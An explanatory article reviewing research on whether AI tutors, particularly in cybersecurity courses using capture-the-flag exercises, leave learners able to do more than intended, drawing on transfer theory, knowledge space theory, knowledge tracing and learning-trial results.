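# When AI tutors teach people more than their designers intended, especially in cybersecurity

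## What it means for an AI tutor to teach more than intended

An AI tutor is a system built on a language model and set up to teach a chosen subject through hints, questions and explanations. Universities have tried such tutors in programming courses and, more recently, in computer security courses. The designer wants the tutor to teach some things and not others, but learners may come away able to do more than the designer intended. In most subjects this would be welcome, but in computer security it can be a problem for people who never took the course, because attackers need much of the same knowledge as defenders.

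SENSAI is one such tutor, used in an introductory security course at a public university in the United States. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger et al., 2026) includes the instructions sent to the underlying model with each student's question. Under these instructions, the tutor should guide the learner with probing questions, avoid giving answers directly, and decline requests unrelated to the current exercise. It receives the student's latest saved file and recent commands, but it has no solutions to the exercises.

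The exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs. The student gets a short description of a task and a practice computer system with a string of text, the "flag", hidden inside it. She has to break into the system to read the flag, which she then submits as proof. Early challenges come with detailed directions and later ones with very few.

A student on a course like this might spend a semester asking sensible questions, getting hints and solving her exercises. By the end, she can examine a commercial product she has at home and spot a weakness in its security, a skill the syllabus never mentioned. Whether the tutor taught her that, and whether anything went wrong, depends on how she learned to do it.

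Whether a tutor teaches more than intended also depends on the intended boundary, which is the set of skills the designer meant learners to be able to gain from the tutor. Designers do not necessarily write this boundary down. SENSAI's instructions cover how to answer and which requests to refuse, but do not list the skills a student should or should not leave with. The syllabus comes closer to such a list, but an outsider still has to infer the boundary, and two outsiders may well infer different ones.

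### How it can happen

The simplest possibility is that the tutor gives away more than its designer intended. SENSAI ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and the instructions to behave like a patient mentor made some replies less likely without removing anything from the model. Keeping the solutions off the system helps, but a capable model can often work them out. Language models also vary their replies from one run to the next, so the same question may get a hint one time and a full answer another.

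A tutor that leaks an answer breaks its instructions, but it teaches more than intended only if the answer conveys a skill that the course meant to leave out. SENSAI's designers had it withhold solutions so that students would do the thinking themselves. A student who copies a leaked answer to an assigned exercise learns nothing outside the syllabus and may learn less than the course intended.

A learner can also go further than planned even when every reply was appropriate. Suppose our student learned in one module how to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, and in another how encryption protects data. Neither module covered inspecting the encryption in someone else's product, but a student who has learned both can start to do it. Psychologists call it transfer when someone applies what they learned in one task to a different task that nobody taught them. An instructor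 who read all her conversations might not object to any single reply.

A student may also misuse a skill that the course meant to teach. Suppose she learns to break into a practice system, as intended, and then tries it on a real system without the owner's permission. By the definition above, the tutor did not teach more than intended, because the skill was on the syllabus even though this use of it was not. A critic would have to argue that the course should not have taught the skill, or should not have taught it to her, which is a complaint about the curriculum or admissions.

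These cases call for different remedies. A filter on the tutor's replies might catch a solution that the tutor reveals by mistake, but there is little for it to catch when a student combines harmless lessons, and nothing when the tutor taught only what its designers intended.

### Why attack and defence share skills

A dual-use skill can be used to protect or to harm, and many security skills are dual-use. Anyone who wants to repair a flaw in a program must first find it and understand what it would allow an intruder to do, and an intruder starts with the same work. This is why companies hire testers to break into their systems, using the same techniques as an intruder but with permission under a contract.

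The same overlap is also a problem for AI policymakers. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, a law-firm summary of that international report, it can be difficult to restrict harmful uses of AI in this field without slowing defensive work, such as building systems that find weaknesses before attackers do. The overlap is only partial, since writing a sound repair, watching a network for intruders and recovering after a break-in are mostly defenders' work, while an attacker has to stay hidden and profit from the break-in. But a beginners' course spends much of its time on skills that both attackers and defenders use.

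*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes how capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs) now serve both to teach people and to test what AI systems can do. The same kind of exercise can therefore be part of a course grade, a trial of human attackers or a company's evaluation of its latest model. In each case, a solved CTF means only that a person or an AI broke into a system that had a planted weakness and, usually, nobody guarding it.

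### Tutors, chatbots and agents

A general chatbot may run on the same model as a tutor. The two differ in their instructions, the information they receive about the learner's work, and the range of subjects they will discuss. A student who asks a chatbot for a finished answer will often get one, and Tompkins and colleagues note a growing worry among educators that students use chatbots to skip the struggle that learning requires. A tutor's limits apply only to the tutor, so a student it refuses can ask a general chatbot if one is available.

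An AI agent does a task itself by running tools and commands, looking at the results and trying again, whereas a chatbot gives advice that the user has to understand and carry out. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) set CTF challenges for Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, using requests that contained no meaningful security knowledge. A person stood by mainly to deal with stalled processes. The person in such a set-up need not learn anything, whatever the agent achieves.

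An experiment that compares people with and without AI can mislead, because the people with AI may be contributing very little. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends also testing the AI alone. If it does as well alone as with a person, the experiment has measured what the AI can do, and the person has only relayed its answers.

### Uplift and retained skill

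Assisted performance is what a person can do while the AI is available. To find out how much of it the AI accounts for, a researcher needs comparable people who attempt the same task without it. The gap between the two groups is the uplift:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

If 50% of people succeed with AI and 30% succeed without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way for a trial that the British government's AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. The people without AI should keep their other resources. Vaccaro and colleagues would give them search engines and documentation, because otherwise the experiment shows only that it is hard to work without any help.

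Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide performance with AI by performance without it. A ratio of 1 means that the AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. Because the ratio has no units, it is easier to compare a task scored in points with one scored in items per minute. The ratio may also vary less than a difference would when groups start from different levels.

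But a ratio can give a very different impression of the same result. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, gives the example of a rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 58% to 60%. Both are differences of 2 percentage points, but the ratio is 3 in the first case and about 1.03 in the second. Two results can also have the same ratio but very different percentage-point differences. *What's the Risk*, an explainer on medical statistics, gives the example of two studies with a ratio of 2, one comparing 0.1% with 0.2% and the other comparing 45% with 90%. The claim "AI doubles the success rate" could therefore describe a difference of 0.1 percentage points or one of 45.

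A high starting success rate also limits the ratio. If 66% of a skilled group succeed unaided, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.5, however good the AI is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly says that well-equipped groups such as states may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but that a modest improvement in their capabilities could matter more.

When nobody succeeds unaided, calculating the ratio means dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinity as a warning that the AI has given people an ability they lacked. That seems right if the true unaided success rate is zero, but in a small trial it may not be. If one person in ten could do the task alone, a group of twenty would still produce no successes about 12% of the time. The sensible course is to give both figures, as *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*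 advises medical researchers to do.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses "treatment effect" instead of "uplift", because "uplift" implies an improvement and access to AI may leave people no better off, or worse. Uplift can still be negative if it is defined as a difference.

None of this tells us what people can do once the AI has gone. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, separate performance, which an observer sees during the task, from learning, which lasts and which the learner can carry to new problems alone. A student who crams the night before a test may perform well and retain little. Retained skill is what a person can still do after someone takes the AI away. As a number, it compares two groups:

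retained skill = unaided score after AI-supported learning − unaided score after ordinary learning

In a hypothetical study, a researcher randomly assigns half of the 200 beginners in a security course to an AI tutor and the other half to ordinary teaching with the same exercises. All the students attempt a similar challenge at three points.

| Share who succeed | Tutor group | Ordinary group | Difference |
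|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course, unaided | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| During practice, tutor available to its group | 70% | 40% | 30 points (uplift) |
| Two weeks after the course, unaided | 35% | 35% | 0 points (retained skill) |

The uplift is large, but retained skill is zero. If only 25% of the tutor group had succeeded at the end, retained skill would have been −10 points and the uplift would have been the same. That could happen if students let the tutor do the hard part of each exercise and so never practised it.

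The tutor group went from 5% to 35%, as did their classmates, so its members learned something even though their retained skill was zero. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, measures this change in one person's unaided ability over time. Both measures are needed to judge whether an AI tutor taught past the intended boundary. If the challenge in the table had tested a skill that the course meant to leave out, the tutor group would have gone past the boundary, but the students with a human teacher would have gone just as far, and it would be hard to blame the AI.

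### What each kind of evidence can show

To test directly whether a tutor teaches more than intended, researchers would need to write down in advance the limits of what it should teach, measure students' skills beyond those limits before and after the course, and compare the results with those of a group that didn't use the tutor. They have mostly studied other questions, but their studies provide parts of the answer.

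Learning trials come closest to measuring retained skill, because researchers take the AI away and test people again, but much depends on when they retest. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), the unaided exercise came immediately after the assisted one, so the paper describes gains that "carry over" and avoids the word "learning". Such trials also tend to cover harmless subjects like mathematics and essay writing, and their results may not hold for security. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) raises the worry that security students may finish tasks faster with AI guidance but fail to build skills that last without it.

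Security trials measure uplift, or how much AI help improves people's performance on attack tasks. The participants are often novices, meaning people with little or no training in the field, though each study sets its own threshold. The trials can show what participants do with a chatbot, but researchers must test them again without it to find out what they have retained. A general chatbot is also a poor stand-in for a tutor that withholds answers.

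Biology trials examine this question in a setting where people can know what to do without being able to do it by hand. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for recording success at several points in a procedure, along with how people used the AI, instead of a single pass or fail. Results from biology trials can't be converted into cybersecurity figures. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says that even within biology, estimates from written tests should not be compared directly with those from laboratory work.

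Records from real courses show what students ask and what the tutor replies, so they are the best place to look for a tutor that reveals too much. They are less useful for establishing cause. If students who ask focused questions solve more challenges, the questions may have helped, or stronger students may ask better questions. Usage records from general chatbots have the same weakness on a far larger scale. As Fan points out, they capture tasks and outputs but not whether the user could later do the work alone.

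Misuse reports can show that somebody used AI in a real attack, which no classroom study can do. They seldom show what the attacker could have done without it or whether he learned anything from it, and they leave out anyone who wasn't detected. Experts can estimate answers to questions that no one has been able to test, but their estimates are only as good as their understanding of what beginners find difficult.

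## Why learning spreads beyond what was taught

A course would be nearly useless if its students could do only the exercises they had practised, so every teacher relies on some transfer, the application of learned skills to new problems. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about how much transfer occurs. The debate matters to designers who want to limit what a tutor teaches, because a list of permitted topics is enough only if students can't apply their skills outside the topics where they learned them.

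### Near and far transfer

In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth described experiments in which people practised one narrow task and then tried a similar one. In one, people estimated the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They became much more accurate with rectangles, but their estimates for other shapes improved less, and some people did not improve on the new tasks at all. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only where the two share "identical elements". For instance, someone who discovers that he tends to guess too low can correct for it with triangles as well as rectangles.

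If transfer depends on how much two tasks overlap, it should be common between similar tasks and rare between dissimilar ones. In an example from *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019), knowing analytic geometry should help a student with calculus because the two overlap, but knowing Latin sentence structure should not. Psychologists call transfer to a closely related task near transfer and transfer to a remote one far transfer.

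Sala and colleagues combined the evidence on whether working-memory exercises, video games, music and chess produce far transfer, meaning improvement in abilities distant from those trained. The memory exercises improved performance on other memory tasks. But the effect of all this training on more distant abilities, such as reasoning and language, was small at best, and it fell to zero after corrections for placebo effects and for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Chess masters and expert musicians do seem to be more intelligent than average, as Sala and Gobet note in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), and some researchers inferred that chess and music lessons would make children cleverer. Another possible explanation is that clever children are more likely to excel at chess and music.

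*Near and far transfer: Is music special?* disputes an earlier null result for music by Sala and Gobet. It reanalyses their data, finds a significant positive effect, and attributes part of the disagreement to their not separating near transfer from far. A reading programme in American schools provides stronger evidence for far transfer. Researchers randomly assigned thirty schools, and children who followed the programme from first to third grade also did better in mathematics more than a year after it ended. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, attribute about half of the mathematics gain to better reading. But the state mathematics tests were mostly word problems, so a follower of Thorndike could reply that the two subjects had reading in common.

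It is hard to settle how rare far transfer is while people disagree about what counts as far. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame the long stalemate on this disagreement and think it misguided to look for a single effect size. They instead classify studies along nine dimensions, and a task can be near on one and far on another. Three dimensions concern what transfers: the kind of skill, the measured change in performance, and whether the learner has to realise without prompting that the skill applies. The other six concern how the situation where the skill was learned differs from the one where it is used: subject matter, place, time elapsed, purpose, social setting and format (written or spoken, for example).

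*Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reports on children who sell goods in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Researchers posing as customers bought awkward quantities, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram, and noted whether the child got the bill and the change right. In Delhi, at least 96% of the children did so on each purchase by their second try, without writing anything down, but only 15% could do a written division of the kind taught in school. Among schoolchildren who did not work in markets, 56% could do the division, but only about 60% could work out the bill in a pretend market, even with pen and paper and no time limit. The two groups differed in other ways, including a year of schooling, but those differences don't easily explain the gap between the sellers' own market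 and written results. Most of the sellers could calculate in the market but failed when the same sort of calculation came in an unfamiliar form.

Designers usually set a tutor's limits within a subject. If a tutor is meant to teach only half of algebra, the skills in the other half are closely related to the ones it teaches. Learning can spread between them through near transfer, which even sceptics accept, so the long dispute over far transfer matters less here.

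### What a learner is ready to learn next

Knowledge space theory is a mathematical account of which skills are adjacent. In *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, Doignon and Falmagne (2015) call each type of problem an item, such as "solving a quadratic equation with integer coefficients". A learner's knowledge state is the set of items she has mastered. Some sets never occur in practice because nobody can do a harder item without the easier ones it depends on. The sets that do occur are the subject's feasible states.

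The outer fringe of a state is the set of items that the learner could master next without first learning anything else. If K is her current state and q is an item she has not mastered,

q is on the outer fringe of K if K with q added is also a feasible state.

Suppose a school gives its pupils an AI tutor but wants to leave teaching compound interest until the following year.

| Item | Type of problem | Needs first | May the tutor teach it? |
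|---|---|---|---|
| a | Reading a bar chart | Nothing | Yes |
| b | Finding a percentage of an amount | Nothing | Yes |
| c | Calculating a power, such as 1.05³ | Nothing | Yes |
| d | Compound interest | b and c | No |

Four items can make sixteen sets, but only ten are feasible, because the other six contain d without at least one of its two prerequisites. A pupil who has mastered a and b has only c on her outer fringe, the set of items she is ready to learn next. Once the tutor has taught her c, the last item it may teach, her state is {a, b, c} and her outer fringe is d, the one item the school wanted to hold back. She can already add 5% to $100 and calculate 1.05³. To learn d, she only has to see that three years of growth at 5% means multiplying by 1.05 three times, which gives $115.76.

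Wherever the designer draws the line between permitted and forbidden topics, a pupil who has mastered everything she can within the permitted ones will be ready to learn something forbidden, as long as the subject continues beyond the line. This follows from Doignon and Falmagne's assumption that a learner can always get from a smaller feasible state to a larger one that contains it by mastering one item at a time. The whole subject is a larger state than the pupil's, so there is some single item she is ready to learn next. Since she has exhausted the permitted items, that item must be forbidden. A limit on topics therefore determines what the tutor will explain, but does not prevent the pupil from becoming ready to learn something the tutor will not explain.

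She may never take the next step, of course. Suppose that she has a 0.2 chance of working out compound interest in any practice session, and that the chance stays the same until she succeeds. The probability that she has done so after five sessions is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, or about 67%.

The 0.2 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the chance is 0.02 per session, the chance after five sessions is about 10%. But in a class of thirty such pupils, working independently, the chance that it happens for at least one of them is about 95%. Whether a small chance matters depends on whether the designer is worried about the typical learner or about any learner at all.

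Published learning rates mostly describe items that somebody taught. ALEKS, a web-based tutoring system built on knowledge space theory, assesses each student and then offers her items from her outer fringe. Doignon and Falmagne report a median success rate of 93% for elementary school mathematics, from nearly two million learning occasions. This is good evidence that the fringe identifies what students are ready for, but ALEKS also taught them those items. Without teaching, children can miss steps that look small to an adult. In *Does Multi-Component Strategy Training Improve Calculation Fluency Among Poor Performing Elementary School Children?*, children who practised addition strategies made no corresponding gain in subtraction. Few trials test learners on a topic that comes after the one they studied, though a trial of Google's LearnLM tutor did.

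### The cost of withholding a prerequisite

A cautious school might also forbid percentages (b), so that a pupil would have to discover them before she could begin on compound interest. If each discovery has a 20% chance per session, the probability that she makes both within five sessions is about 26%, down from 67% when she needs only one.

Forbidding percentages also prevents the tutor from properly teaching any other permitted topic that depends on them, such as discounts, sales tax or exam marks out of 100. Forbidding c instead would protect d just as well, and the school would lose only c if no other permitted topic uses powers.

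The same choice arises in real subjects. Doignon and Falmagne map ten items from beginning algebra, the hardest of which is an advanced word problem that requires all nine others. A designer could block it by withholding any one of the nine. Withholding the multiplication of a decimal by a whole number would also block five permitted items that depend on it, including graphing a line from its equation, whereas withholding how to write the equation of a line from its slope and a point would block no other permitted item. Some items also have more than one set of prerequisites. Writing the equation of a line has three, and withholding the graphing of lines would rule out only two of them.

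To choose well, the designer needs an accurate map of what depends on what. Builders start by asking experienced teachers whether a student who fails one type of problem is practically certain to fail another. Teachers answer this well for pairs of problem types but less reliably for larger combinations, so a map built from their answers contains many states that no student is ever in. For subjects such as beginning algebra, a further round using students' assessment records removed 99% of these false states. In a field without records on that scale, the designer has only the experts' judgement.

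Skills may also have no strict order to map. According to *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, for almost any two components of arithmetic, some children can be much better at the first and others much better at the second, and the components do not seem to form a clear hierarchy. If so, a pupil could sometimes learn a forbidden item without the prerequisite that the designer withheld.

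### How a tutor estimates what a learner knows

A tutor cannot directly observe what a pupil knows, only whether her answers are right or wrong, and she may guess correctly or slip on a problem she understands. The standard way to deal with this is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University developed for a programming tutor in the early 1990s. Researchers are still refining ways to fit it to data, as in *StanBKT* (2026).

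For each skill, the tutor keeps an estimate of the probability that the student has learned it. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, set out the four numbers that the method requires:

- L, the probability that the student already knows the skill
- G, the probability that she guesses correctly without knowing it
- S, the probability that she slips although she knows it
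- T, the probability that she learns it at each opportunity to practise

After a correct answer, the tutor first revises L in the light of the evidence:

L after a correct answer = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

It then allows for the chance that she learned the skill during the attempt:

new L = revised L + (1 − revised L) × T

Suppose L is 0.40, S is 0.10, and G and T are both 0.20. After a correct answer, the revised L is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the new L is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80. A second correct answer would raise it to about 0.96, above the 0.95 at which a skill counts as mastered in the Carnegie Mellon tutors. A wrong first answer would have lowered L from 0.40 to about 0.26.

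The compound interest example used an invented value of 0.2 for T. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) reports values for 25 students who worked through exercises in the programming language Lisp. The average T was 0.53 for students who later did well on a quiz and 0.48 for the rest. The students had read about each rule beforehand, and the tutor told them immediately when they made a mistake. T would presumably be lower for a rule that nobody taught, though the study gives no figure for this.

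The study also found that students who needed more exercises to reach the tutor's standard for mastery did worse on the quiz (a correlation of −0.44). This suggests a weakness in the method, because the number of exercises should not have predicted quiz scores if the tutor had really brought everyone to mastery. One of several explanations Corbett and Anderson offer is that some students had learned rules that were good enough for the exercises but did not carry over. For instance, a student can handle simple lists in Lisp using her everyday idea of a list, but get stuck later when one list contains another. Two students with the same mastery score could therefore differ in how far they can go beyond the syllabus.

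The standard method also treats skills as independent, so mastering one doesn't change the estimate for another, as *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) points out. In the invented school, a pupil could show complete mastery of percentages and powers while the tutor's estimate for compound interest stayed the same. The tutor would have to set her a compound interest problem to find out whether she could solve one, but the school told it to avoid that topic.

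### Practice and tools

Knowledge space theory can explain why a security tutor restricted to certain topics might leave students able to do things beyond those topics. But the evidence for the theory comes largely from school and college subjects, where each problem is short and has a known answer. Finding a weakness in an unfamiliar computer system can take days of false starts. Someone may understand every part of such a task and still lack the practice to put the parts together, just as someone who knows a laboratory procedure may lack the manual skill to carry it out. Banerjee and colleagues saw a mild version of this in Delhi, where the schoolchildren's written methods were often too slow to use in a real market.

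Tools can have the opposite effect. A pupil who understands neither percentages nor powers can work out compound interest with a spreadsheet function, so the prerequisites for doing it by hand no longer apply. Security work depends on specialised software, some of which performs steps that a beginner could not do by hand. A map of what students must know to do a task unaided may therefore overstate what they need when they have software. Lack of practice makes it harder to go beyond the syllabus and good tools make it easier, but learning rates from algebra or Lisp do not show which effect is larger in security.

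## Learning trials: what people can do once the AI is taken away

Much of the research on retained skill follows an experiment in Turkish high schools, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned about a thousand mathematics students to practise with plain GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or with no AI. As Fan recounts, the students with plain GPT-4 did 48% better than the no-AI group in practice but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. The students with hints did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam.

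The hint tutor more than doubled practice scores, but students who used it were not clearly better at mathematics afterwards than classmates who had practised alone. Some later trials found that people learn less with AI, and others found that they learn more.

### Trials that found a loss

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems, either alone or with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions and would give the answer to anyone who typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. People who had had the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

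That gap is probably too large. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the AI could pass this check by copying. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened people with an unaided pretest instead, and the exclusions fell about equally on both groups. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, still larger than chance would easily explain.

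Some of the remaining gap may reflect patience more than ability. A skipped problem counts as unsolved, and in the second experiment the AI group skipped 10% of the final problems while the others skipped 7%. If the AI group would have solved all the extra problems it skipped, giving up would account for about half of the six-point gap. Participants had little reason to persist, since their pay did not depend on right answers. Most had learned fractions years before, so the experiments are better evidence about effort after AI help than about how people learn a new skill.

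In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library (a package of ready-made code) and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. That gap is 17 percentage points, which means the AI group scored about a quarter lower, although other papers sometimes describe it as "17% lower". The developers with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

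According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why it fails. People who look for weaknesses in software often do the same thing. If the result holds in security courses, a student who has an AI write her scripts could fail to learn the skill that would help her most with an unfamiliar program. But the trial was small and covered only one library.

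Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave first-year computer science students three short programming tasks, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, and analysed the results of 55 students. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the code, and the web group scored 69%. When asked about the tasks immediately afterwards, without their code in front of them, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web group 53%. When tested again after 48 hours, the ChatGPT group scored 39% and the web group 52%.

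Almost the whole gap was there as soon as the students finished, and the ChatGPT group did not forget any faster afterward, which suggests that they had taken in less. They also said they had written 45% of the code they submitted, compared with 81% in the web group. But many of the questions were about details of that code, and people remember less about code they didn't write. Bergh and Vassar did not ask the students to write a new program without help, so we cannot tell whether the ChatGPT group had become worse programmers or only remembered less about three exercises.

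Such gaps do not seem to close with time alone. Fan reviews a trial of 120 people in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

### Trials that found a gain

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students in half of the rooms could use any AI tool, and the rest had the web but no AI. Everyone then took a short test unaided. Students without AI averaged 56.3%, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points.

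To compare results from different tests, researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. The gain here was 0.28 SD, though Contractor and Reyes put it at 0.27 in a July 2026 version of the paper. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.28 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile.

The first test is less reliable because students who had used AI were more likely to admit breaking its rules. When Contractor and Reyes left out everyone who admitted it, the gain fell to 0.15 SD. A second test a week later is more trustworthy because it was unannounced and nobody broke the rules. The gain on that test was 3.9 percentage points, or 0.21 SD. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The students also wrote a second essay without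 AI, and graders rated the essays of those who had used AI earlier somewhat higher, with similar uncertainty.

Right after studying, both groups rated their own knowledge about equally, even though one then scored higher on the test. A week later, students who had had access to AI estimated that it had raised their scores by 3.0 percentage points on average, close to the measured 3.9. Students without access estimated that it would have raised theirs by 25.5 points. A university that surveyed its students about an AI tutor could therefore get a good or very poor estimate of its effect, depending on whom it asked and how.

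That was a general chatbot with no instructions to teach. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a purpose-built tutor with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. All the pupils used the same practice software, with videos, exercises and worked solutions, for one mathematics lesson. Half of them also had an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers and took them through a problem step by step after a mistake. Separately, the researchers required half of the pupils to get three answers in a row right before moving on, which they called the mastery condition.

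The rule on its own produced many more runs of three correct answers but no clear improvement a week later. The AI tutor on its own also made almost no difference. Pupils who had both did best. A week later, 40.2% of them answered a question on the first exercise correctly, against 37.0% of pupils who had the rule but no tutor. A gap that large would occur by chance about 6.5% of the time, and this was the most favourable of several comparisons, so the gain may not be real. If it is, three points is respectable for one lesson, since the practice itself added only about four points on the same exercise.

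Oreopoulos and colleagues also looked at how the tutor changed practice. After a mistake, pupils with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right, and they needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer. But getting back to a correct answer took them nearly three minutes longer, so they got through less of the lesson.

Gains have been small over longer periods too. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils used the Khan Academy practice site with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which was set to coach rather than give answers. Their mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. Because pupils got the site and the tutor together, the tutor's share of that gain is unknown.

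Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of fourteen other studies of AI and learning and found a mean gain of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). AI seems to help learning a little on average, but the studies covered tools ranging from tutors that withhold answers to chatbots that write the student's essay.

### Questions on the next topic

All the results so far concern material that people had studied with the AI. A tutor that teaches more than intended would also have to improve people's performance on something it had not covered, and few trials test this.

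The best evidence comes from a trial in five British secondary schools, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025). The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, used Eedi's mathematics site in class. The site has short units arranged in sequences of five, each unit building on the one before. A pupil who got the first question of a unit wrong received help and tried again. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a hint written in advance and 74 to receive live tutoring by text chat. The site then randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with a human tutor checking every message before the pupil saw it.

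When pupils retried a question they had just got wrong, 93.0% succeeded after help from LearnLM, 91.2% after help from a human tutor, and 65.4% after a written hint. The researchers then looked at the first question of the next unit, which pupils answered before receiving any help on that topic.

| Help received on the previous unit | Correct on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|
| LearnLM, with a human tutor checking | 66.2% |
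| Human tutor alone | 60.7% |
| Written hint | 56.2% |

A pupil who guessed would be right 25% of the time. LearnLM's lead over the human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4. This means that, given the data and the researchers' statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that range, which runs from a small disadvantage for LearnLM to a large advantage. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. Its ten-point lead over written hints is much more certain.

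Human tutors reviewed LearnLM's messages, so the trial did not test an AI tutor working alone. They approved about three-quarters of the messages with no changes or trivial ones and rewrote the rest, most often because the pupil was losing patience with LearnLM's questions. Their editing may have improved the results. But several tutors reported picking up techniques from LearnLM, and if they used these in their own sessions, the difference between those sessions and LearnLM's would shrink. The next unit came up as soon as a pupil finished the last one, so the question measured how far learning carried over to new material but not how long it lasted. The companies were also testing their own product.

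Oreopoulos and colleagues also tested pupils on material they had not practised. They randomly assigned each pupil one of two topics and a week later asked questions about both. The tutor made essentially no difference on the unpractised topic. But the two topics did not build on each other. In sixth grade, for instance, they were percentages and dividing fractions. The LearnLM trial instead tested pupils on a question one step beyond what they had just learned, where theories of transfer would predict some benefit. The two results are compatible if good tutoring helps with the next step but not with mathematics in general.

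People don't necessarily learn skills they can use on their own when an AI improves their work. Fan describes a 117-person trial in which ChatGPT raised essay scores but made no detectable difference to what people learned or could apply elsewhere.

### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

The usual explanation for why some groups lost and others gained is that people learn from an AI when they ask it for explanations but not when they ask it for answers. Contractor and Reyes had an assistant read their students' chat logs. Of the students who used AI, 61% worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, 9% had it do the work for them, and most of the rest did both. On the test a week later, the students who worked with the AI scored 0.24 SD above those who had no AI, and the students who had it do the work scored 0.24 SD below. The last figure is very uncertain because that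 group had only about seven people.

Liu and colleagues have larger numbers. In their second experiment they asked people how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the AI | People | Final problems solved, unaided | Change from pretest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | +5 points |
| Did not use it | 37 | 89% | +11 points |
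| Had no AI | 277 | 77% | +1 point |

The people who took answers did worst, and those who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had AI. But people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so taking answers may not have caused the worse results. The 37 people in the third row of the table had an assistant and ignored it, so they practised in much the same way as the people who had none. Yet they solved 89% of the final problems, against 77% for the people without AI. An unused assistant can hardly have taught them anything, so the difference must come mostly from chance or from the kind of person who turns down help, perhaps someone more confident or more stubborn.

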